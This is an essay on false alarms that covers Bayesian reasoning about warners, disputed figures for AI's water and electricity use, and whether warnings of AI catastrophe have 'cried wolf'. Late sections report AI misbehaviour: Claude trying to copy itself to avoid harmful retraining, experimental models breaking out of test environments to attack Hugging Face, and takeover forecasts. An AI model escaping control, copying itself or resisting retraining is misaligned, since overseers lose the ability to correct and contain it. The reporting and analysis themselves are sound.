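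The accurate warner would get through ten warnings without a disaster about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the exaggerator about 95% of the time. If we began 50% confident that we were listening to the accurate warner, ten apparent false alarms in a row should lower our confidence only to about 39% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95)). If the first warning had been followed by a disaster, our confidence should have risen to 91%.

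Now suppose a forecaster says that each disaster they warn about has a 90% chance of happening, and we think it equally likely that they are right or that the real chance is 0.5%. After one warning with no disaster, the probability that they are right falls from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.995), or about 9%. If they had said 5% instead of 90%, it would take about fifty warnings without a disaster for the probability to fall that far.

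*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, similarly advises people to ask what probability the warner gave before deciding that the warning failed. This only works if the warner gave one. Someone who says that a technology "could be catastrophic" can never be clearly wrong, but listeners may think they meant that catastrophe was likely and judge them by that.

The calculation assumes that the disasters were unrelated and that nobody tried to prevent them. Ten warnings about the same danger are closer to one warning than to ten. And when people do try to prevent a disaster, as they did with the year-2000 bug, its absence is much weaker evidence of whether the warner was right.

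### When it pays to act

An unlikely danger may still be worth acting on. An action that would prevent the whole loss is worth its cost on average if it costs less than the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion justifies spending up to $5 billion. If a loss would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1%, even though up to 99 in every 100 alarms would be false.

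In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier compares spending on the year-2000 bug to buying fire insurance, because the risk was real enough to need covering. By this reasoning, a quiet new year does not show that the money was wasted. But people can still pay too much for insurance, which is close to what Quiggin says happened.

People can also reach different answers with the same rule. Suppose a shepherd would lose 100 times as much from a wolf attack as from raising the alarm. The neighbours have to leave their own work to help, and they would lose only ten times as much from the attack as from making the trip. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd's expected loss from an attack is five times the loss from raising the alarm, but the neighbours' expected loss is only half the loss from making the trip. They may stay at home even if they believe the shepherd completely.

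A campaigner could easily mistake this for distrust and try to make the warning more frightening, but it would be better to ask for something cheaper or offer to share the cost. Many small firms were in the neighbours' position in 1999. Officials urged them to look for faults in advance, but most firms could have repaired the faults quickly once they appeared.

### Fear of giving a false alarm

Fear of blame can also keep people from giving a warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when nobody else was giving the warning and when there was little objective evidence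 for it.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to give the warning averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe danger from AI than for warning of a likely but smaller one. They have some reason to worry, since critics already accuse AI safety campaigners of false alarms.

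These studies measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations, where neither their careers nor anyone's life was at stake. But the fear of blame seems justified. In another study, judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justifiable if the danger had not appeared, although the outcome could not change whether the warning was reasonable when it was given.

Caviola and colleagues suggest systems that let experts give warnings anonymously. These would protect people who are afraid to speak but make it harder to check a warner's past record. Stating the odds doesn't have this drawback. When a danger did not occur, participants trusted a warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said it was unlikely.

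## Claims about AI's water and electricity use

Stating the odds or assumptions behind a warning helps only if people repeat them with the warning. One of the best-known claims about AI is that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. It began in 2023 as an academic estimate with clearly stated assumptions, but about 17 months later people were repeating it without most of them.

### From fifty responses to one email

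Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, consumed 500 ml of water for roughly 10 to 50 responses of 150 to 300 words. "Consumed" means that the water evaporated or otherwise did not return to its source.

The researchers assumed each response took 4 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, based on a rough figure from OpenAI. They multiplied this by the water that evaporates per unit of electricity, both in cooling the data centre and at the power stations that supply it. For an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, this came to 16.9 ml per response, including 2.2 ml that evaporated at the data centre. The total ranged from 7.1 ml in Ireland to 47.5 ml in Washington State, where the researchers counted evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. They left out the water that factories use to make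 chips.

In September 2024 the *Washington Post* published a much larger figure, calculated with Shaolei Ren, one of the paper's authors. It reported that GPT-4, a newer model, consumed 519 ml of water to write one 100-word email. The Post warned in the article's opening, which beSpacific's *A bottle of water per email* reproduces, that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". Two days later, in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, Crouse (2024) said the figure was based on the 2023 paper, although that paper's estimate was about thirty times smaller and concerned a different model. Fortune and the fact-checking site Snopes repeated the figure, and people on social media applied it to any prompt. The email was still a popular example in June 2026, when the technology site BGR published Fadilpasic's *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming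 Far More Water* (2026).

Ren never published the calculation, but Andy Masley, an independent researcher, tries to reconstruct it in *I might have found the specific way*. Ren seems to have started with a smaller model that used about 5 Wh per email, then multiplied by 26 because rumours put GPT-4 at about 26 times the size. That gives roughly the 140 Wh the newspaper assumed. But GPT-4 reportedly used only part of its network for each word, and tests of the smaller model ran on equipment far less efficient than that of a busy commercial service.

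Masley concludes that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times too high. The exact factor is a guess, since it comes from multiplying several uncertain corrections, but a simple check suggests that 140 Wh was much too high. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts. An email that used 140 Wh would have needed the whole server for 50 seconds, but such servers handle many requests at once. In Bateman and Masley's *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Masley says that Ren no longer agrees with the statistic.

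The 2023 paper's estimate of AI's water use was reasonable for its time. The serious error came later, in a calculation that nobody else could check. Campaigners against GM food, by contrast, relied on experiments that were weak from the start.

### Google's five drops

In August 2025 Google published measurements from its own servers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot, used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml (about five drops) of water. Two months earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given similar figures for an average ChatGPT query, but without explaining what they included.

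Google's water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) both point out that it leaves out power stations' water use. It also leaves out the water used to train the model. Yet Elsworth and colleagues call their figure orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates, including Li and colleagues' estimate, which was mostly power-station water.

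A fairer comparison also counts the water used to generate the electricity. At the American average that Li and colleagues used, about 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 Wh consumes about 0.75 ml, which brings Google's total to about 1 ml. A modern American toilet uses about 6 litres per flush, though most of that water returns to rivers after treatment.

| Estimate | Electricity | Water | Water at power stations | Responses per toilet flush |
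|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 response, US average (Li and colleagues) | 4 Wh | 16.9 ml | Included | About 360 |
| GPT-4 email (*Washington Post*) | 140 Wh | 519 ml | Included | About 12 |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 ml | Not stated | About 19,000 |
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | Left out | About 23,000 |
| Median Gemini prompt, with power stations added | 0.24 Wh | About 1 ml | Included | About 6,000 |

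On the same basis, the 2023 estimate is about 17 times Google's 2025 figure, not 65 times. Much of the remaining difference may come from real gains in efficiency. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies that the median prompt used nearly 8 Wh a year earlier, twice what Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3.

The median also describes a short, ordinary prompt. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) accepts about 0.3 Wh as the right order of magnitude for such a prompt, but says the figure doesn't apply to a request to read several long documents and write a report. A few very demanding requests barely change the median, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would underestimate total electricity use.

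### "Ten times a Google search"

The best-known claim about electricity is that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) traces it to a 2023 interview in which the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a search. A researcher then multiplied 0.3 Wh per search, a figure from a 2009 Google blog post, by ten. The chairman had no connection with OpenAI, and search technology had changed completely since 2009.

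Luccioni and colleagues then examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 repeated the claim, and 75 gave an energy figure for a query without citing a source or mentioning uncertainty. The claim may have been roughly right for 2023 but was probably about ten times too high by 2025. Even 1,000 prompts at Google's figure would use less than 1% of the 30 kilowatt-hours an American household uses in a day, according to Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*.

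Old estimates can also be too low. A 2019 paper estimated that one unusually large training procedure emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes, and journalists applied this figure to AI training in general. The figure was far too high for most models then, but training Meta's Llama 3 models later emitted 40 times as much. Some industry figures are also poorly supported. Luccioni and colleagues found no clear calculation behind the consultancy BCG's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%.

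### The correction to *Empire of AI*

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google had proposed in Cerrillos, part of Santiago in Chile. According to WIRED (2025), the book said the data centre could require "more than one thousand times" the water used by the whole local population. Masley questioned the figure, and Hao and a Chilean collaborator traced the error to a government document that had given residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger.

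Hao (2025) thanked Masley, took full responsibility and published a correction in December 2025, writing that the data centre could use more water than all of the roughly 88,000 residents combined. Google had told the government that the site could use up to 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. Residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019.

The two still disagree about that maximum. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley puts realistic use at about 22% of the residents' total. Hao replies that discounting the maximum for a site that does not exist would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Masley's figure is probably closer to what the site would use in a year, because data centres rarely run at their maximum for long. But Hao's figure also matters, because a water company has to be able to supply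 the maximum on the hottest day.

Hao made a second correction that received less attention. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, but that range was Li and colleagues' projection for water withdrawn, most of which power stations return. Their projection for consumption was about a tenth as large. Hao corrected both errors within months of the book's publication, far sooner than *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper.

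### Concern and factual error

In a 2025 poll, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental effects and 41% were at least very concerned, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. McDermott and Sanders reported for the Associated Press that fewer people in the poll were highly concerned about meat production or air travel. Livestock farming currently warms the climate much more than AI does, so this ranking is weak evidence that people worry too much about AI's effects, though they may reasonably worry more about an industry that is growing so fast.

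Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 American adults in January 2026. In *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*, it reports that 39% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4% thought they were mostly good. Among people who had heard a lot about data centres, 63% thought they were mostly bad for the environment, according to Pew's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*. News coverage could have informed these people or misled them, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

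None of these surveys asked people how much water or electricity AI uses, so they don't show how many people believe the bottle claim. Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* came closer in May 2023, but it presented the claim as a fact by asking people whether they were aware that an average conversation required about 16 ounces of water. About 10% said they were.

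*From Perception to Action* (2026) was the most direct test of factual belief, but its 77 participants are too few to represent the public, and it did not cover water. Of those participants, 88% misjudged how much energy chatbots use, some guessing too high and others too low. When asked how many ChatGPT prompts would use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14, 26% said 100. At the study's own figure of 0.3 to 0.4 Wh per prompt, the answer is closer to 30 or 40, so these people underestimated how much energy a prompt uses.

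### Peak demand and missing data

Campaigners have a much stronger case when they talk about local effects and total use. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that American data centres, which used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, could use 6.7% to 12% in 2028. The paper, which Ren also co-wrote, examines the capacity of local pipes rather than the water used for each response.

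Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that data centres consumed about 0.2% of American freshwater in 2023. But much of the national total goes to irrigation, and farms mostly don't draw on the public systems that supply towns. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 data centres could account for 4% to 7% of the water consumed from public systems, because they evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with 12% for other users.

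A data centre's water use on its peak day is also often six times its daily average, and that day tends to come in a heatwave, when the town needs water too. The request for one proposed site in Newton County, Georgia, was 6 million gallons (23 million litres) a day, and an official of the local water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues estimate that meeting new demand across the country through 2030 would take 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of extra capacity if data centres are no more water-efficient than in 2024. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. With large efficiency gains, the estimate falls to 227 to 604 million.

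Outsiders struggle to check any of this because operators rarely disclose their peak use. Fewer than a third of operators measure how efficiently they use water, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026). Companies that publish water figures usually give annual totals, and Silicon Canals notes that these do not show how much water went to AI. Luccioni and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, and found that 84% of its use in May 2025 went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Bad estimates spread partly because this secrecy left journalists with few better numbers to print.

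### The disputes of 2026

By mid-2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that 65% opposed one in their area, including majorities in both parties, and that "water" was among the words opponents used most. Gallup found that seven in ten opposed AI data centres, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Most Americans Oppose AI Data Centers In Their Communities, New Poll Shows* reported that 18% of opponents mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy.

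Local campaigns against data centers have had mixed success. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) describes communities across North Carolina blocking new sites. In October the city council of Aurora, Colorado, rejected a moratorium while residents shouted "shame" (Harford, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, 2026). Residents of San Jose, California, are demanding a moratorium and studies of the health and environmental effects (The Santa Clara, *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters*, 2026).

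Opponents of data centres have better arguments than the bottle claim. Lochbuie, a small Colorado town, has passed a five-year moratorium on data centres. Its mayor defends it in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), citing shrinking reservoirs, dependence on mountain snow and the fact that one large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. Many voters care more about money. In a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, people shown pairs of worries about data centres picked utility costs 64% of the time (*NEW POLLING*).

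The bottle claim probably helped campaigners at first by making people aware that AI uses water. It is unlikely to have caused the recent surge in opposition, though. The claim spread widely in late 2024, but the University of Virginia researchers date the steepest fall in support to the first half of 2026, when many more towns faced proposals. There is also little sign that correcting the claim has hurt the campaigns, since opposition kept growing after Hao's correction.

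The damage may be greater among officials and others who check the figures, though none of these polls measured that. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, already disputes what news outlets and lawmakers have said about water. A claim about single prompts also lets companies give a true answer, such as Google's "five drops", that doesn't help a town work out whether it has enough water for a heatwave.

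Campaigns that focus too narrowly on water could also make the electricity problem worse. Operators can avoid evaporating water by using dry cooling, but this uses more electricity. Han and colleagues report that one company expects evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana sites to cut electricity demand when the grid is under most strain by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. Promising a town "zero water" may therefore increase demand for electricity, and some of the power stations that meet that demand will evaporate water elsewhere.

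## Warnings of AI catastrophe and the charge of false alarm

Google could answer part of the argument about water by metering its own servers, but nobody can measure the chance that AI will destroy humanity, so people who warn of it can offer only arguments and estimates. Critics reply that these people have been wrong before. Judging that charge requires knowing what they said and whether enough time has passed to check it.

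### What people said, and when

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, or about how likely it is, and events can prove it wrong. A policy request is different, because a rule may be sensible even if the technology turns out to be harmless. Many warnings about AI are claims only that something could happen, so they are neither predictions nor policy requests.

| Warning | Date | Stated probability | Kind | When anyone can check it |
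|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2 model | February 2019 | None | Possibility (misuse) | Already: little sign of misuse by November 2019 |
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause | March 2023 | None | Policy request | No date |
| One-sentence statement on extinction | May 2023 | None | Policy request that assumes a possibility | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton expects smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years | 2023 | None | Prediction about timing | 2028 to 2043 |
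| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Near certainty, on one condition | Prediction | Only if someone builds superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei fears AI agents could take over the internet | September 2026 | None | Possibility | March to September 2027 |
| Paul Christiano on AI takeover | November 2026 | About 10% in one year, near 50% in three | Prediction | November 2027 and November 2029 |

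GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI at first released only a small version, because it thought people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions over nine months and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had not warned of extinction, though some people now remember this as a failed prediction of doom. GPT-2 is still the closest case in the table to a false alarm, though it did little harm.

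In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither text gives a probability or a date for a catastrophe. No leading company paused, and stronger systems followed without a catastrophe. That counts a little against anyone who signed the letter because they expected the next model to be disastrous, but the letter doesn't predict this.

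In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. This is the most confident warning in the table, but it applies only if someone builds superintelligence, and it gives no date. The fact that we are still alive therefore doesn't refute the warning, but it also can't yet be counted as a correct prediction.

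Warnings became more specific in 2026. On 12 September Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his worry that, without guardrails, within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other industry statements were policy requests. Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies issued a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress.

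Christiano went furthest in giving odds. He developed a widely used method of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would run things as humans do now, and that someone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Hinton's speech at the event as alarming too.

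Estimates of the "high risk" soon followed, and they are easy to confuse. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His three-year estimate is near 50%, but it applies only if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In a podcast interview, he also gives a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that estimate and the 10% rest on the same assumptions, his estimates imply that such a system would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over within the year (0.10 ÷ 0.33). A headline that gave "one in three" as the chance of a takeover would more than triple his one-year estimate.

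If no AI takeover has happened by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against an estimate of 10%. Reaching November 2029 without one would be stronger evidence, unless the companies had taken the steps Christiano wants, which include halting work on better algorithms until they can protect their research from theft. People might then argue about whether those steps prevented a disaster or were never needed, as they still do about the year-2000 bug. The public is also more likely to notice when such a warning doesn't come true than when it does, because a takeover could leave few people able to credit Christiano for his.

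### The charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose told a panel of technologists that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, told the same panel that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world.

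The historical record gives Guo's account little support. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested about overhead electric wires after several people died. But there seems to be no record of experts arguing that either technology would wipe out humanity. A closer precedent is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and agreed that the machine was safe. AI specialists have been unable to offer the public a similar assurance, and some of the most eminent are themselves warning of catastrophe.

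Roose's charge is more serious. Early in 2025, a supporter of AI safety checked several prominent examples of it and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. The supporter also asked for such predictions on Twitter and received none. The test was modest, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already sympathetic, and the standard was strict. At least one old statement comes close to meeting that standard. In November 2014, Elon Musk wrote in an online comment, which soon disappeared, that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most.

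The audit did find some embarrassing policy proposals. Regulators often sort AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict rules for models trained with 10²³ operations or more. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". GPT-3, released in 2020, had used about three times that many operations, and Meta had already published the weights of a model above the limit for anyone to download. People who hear that a model needs such rules will reasonably assume that somebody thinks it is dangerous, even though proposing strict rules for a harmless model is not the same as predicting that it will cause a disaster.

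Critics told the auditor that Stop AI, a protest group, had gone further, once claiming that any model above the same threshold risked causing extinction and demanding that companies delete such models. The auditor could not verify this but did not find it surprising. People also disagreed about how to describe an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that the company would retrain it to behave badly, and Claude sometimes tried to copy itself elsewhere. A popular social media account announced that Claude had tried to steal its own weights and that readers might be dead soon. One of the researchers complained that readers would think Claude had tried to escape in real life, while others defended the post as a fair summary. As with the claim about the bottle of water, this one started from real research, but people left out the conditions as they repeated it.

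Roose is therefore largely wrong about what the warnings predicted, though partly right about the impression they left. Most of the prominent warnings set no deadline, so they have not failed, but campaigners cannot expect much credit for that. The auditor accepted this, and wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf.

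### The backlash that has not come yet

Another supporter had worried about this in 2023, soon after politicians and company heads began to take the risk of extinction seriously. This writer argued that the movement might have succeeded too early, because dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, and leaders who had spoken up would be embarrassed. The real danger might then approach just as people stopped listening. The writer advised campaigners to say openly that they did not know when such AI would arrive.

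Several readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and sometimes harmful things, so nobody would feel that the warnings had been false alarms. Events up to late 2026 support the readers, since public concern is high and the people giving warnings have moved their dates closer. But the closer dates also make the original worry more pressing. Those from Amodei and Christiano fall between 2027 and 2029, and if nothing dramatic happens by then, critics will have specific statements to quote, which they lacked in 2024.

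### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Most warnings of AI catastrophe depend on predictions about earlier steps, which can be checked before any catastrophe happens. One is that AI will improve faster than most people expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that AI reached the winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. This counts against the view that dangerous capabilities must be far away.

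The argument for catastrophe also depends on AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), OpenAI reported in 2026 that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. Amodei cited the attack, which took place in July, as a reason to slow down. Until recently, sceptics could say that such behaviour existed only in thought experiments and contrived tests.

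The evidence is much weaker for the last steps. An attack on a website does not show that AI could defeat every attempt to shut it down, or that it would kill people if it could. The events of 2026 have therefore strengthened the general warning that companies may lose control of powerful systems more than the claim that everyone will die, which also depends on how much more capable AI becomes and whether researchers learn to control it first.

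### What the public believes

In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, on behalf of *Politico*, how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with 17% calling it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

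The timing may have raised these figures, since interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. But many people were already worried. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower number does not mean that concern doubled over the summer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, gives a higher figure again.

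| Survey | When, in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico* | September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned. These surveys therefore do not measure what probability people have in mind, if any. In Jain's survey, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. These voters may think the danger is distant or that nothing can be done, or they may have given an opinion they had hardly considered before.

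The Chapman University Survey of American Fears is often quoted alongside these polls, but its most prominent results concern other dangers. In the 2026 survey, AI harming the political process was the third most common fear and AI hurting the economy was seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. Researchers collected the answers in the spring, so the September warnings cannot explain them. The survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less.

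The ranking shows how many people share each fear, and a fear can be widespread without being anyone's strongest. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion Tangermann (2026) draws in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* that people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal illness. Ashley Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, also cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

Warnings about rogue AI do not seem to have replaced more ordinary worries. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The survey also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March despite the alarming news in between.

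### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard University, and Soares tested how an advocate's talk changes people's estimates of the risk. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book to about 180 people. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions too. People answered the same survey before and after, and 89 completed both.

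They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by only one, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before the talk began. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with it in a national poll in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous survey.

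The result is better evidence of who changed their minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were genuinely changing their beliefs. It could also mean that one persuasive hour made people surer about a question on which specialists disagree. Nobody followed up with the audience, so the effect may not have lasted.

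### Why expert disagreement prevents a simple verdict

The Harvard question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher numbers. If nine researchers say 1% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. The median therefore describes a typical researcher but doesn't show how alarmed the most worried researchers are.

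These answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. Individual experts disagree even more widely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, and Christiano puts the risk of takeover near 50% within three years on the condition described above. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton for work on neural networks, called fears that AI threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". The experts are also answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction without setting a time limit, while Christiano estimates the chance, within three years, of a takeover that people might survive.

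Specialists are less worried than the public about AI in general. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, from medical diagnosis to warfare. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. With GM food, such a gap would suggest excess public fear, because scientists could check GM food against decades of disease records. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, and knowing how to build a language model does not show that someone can predict what its successors will do.

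Who is mistaken therefore depends on which experts are right. If the true chance of extinction is 5%, the Americans who called the risk moderate have a reasonable view, and most of the Harvard audience overestimated it. If the chance is 50%, those Americans are too calm. People who are nearly certain either way are easier to criticise, because the evidence does not justify such confidence. But some of the 17% who answered "almost certain" may have meant only that AI could destroy humanity, not that it would.

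### The "hoax"

In a series of social media posts on 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and named himself the "Hoax Buster". He compared the idea to warnings about climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and took the call on stage, has also called the risks overblown.

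Trump's remarks encourage blanket trust because calling the whole danger a hoax leaves out any uncertainty. The reports of his posts mention no evidence that would justify this. A person can reasonably argue that the risk is small or, as Trump also did, that slowing down would give China the lead. When British ministers said that beef was safe, they had banned the sale of the most dangerous offal. The Trump administration has taken a precaution too. Transformer reports that the president signed an order creating a voluntary scheme to evaluate advanced AI models, which seems inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax.

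Most Americans were not persuaded, at least at first. In the *Politico* poll, which was under way when Trump published his posts, 60% of his voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider in a poll taken a few days later. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Because the two polls asked different questions, they do not show that the parties moved apart in between. But if leaders keep treating the danger as a party issue, belief in it could become a sign of party loyalty, as belief about climate change already has.

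Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from freely available AI models. Some AI safety groups do have wealthy donors, but that does not show that the warnings were coordinated or false.

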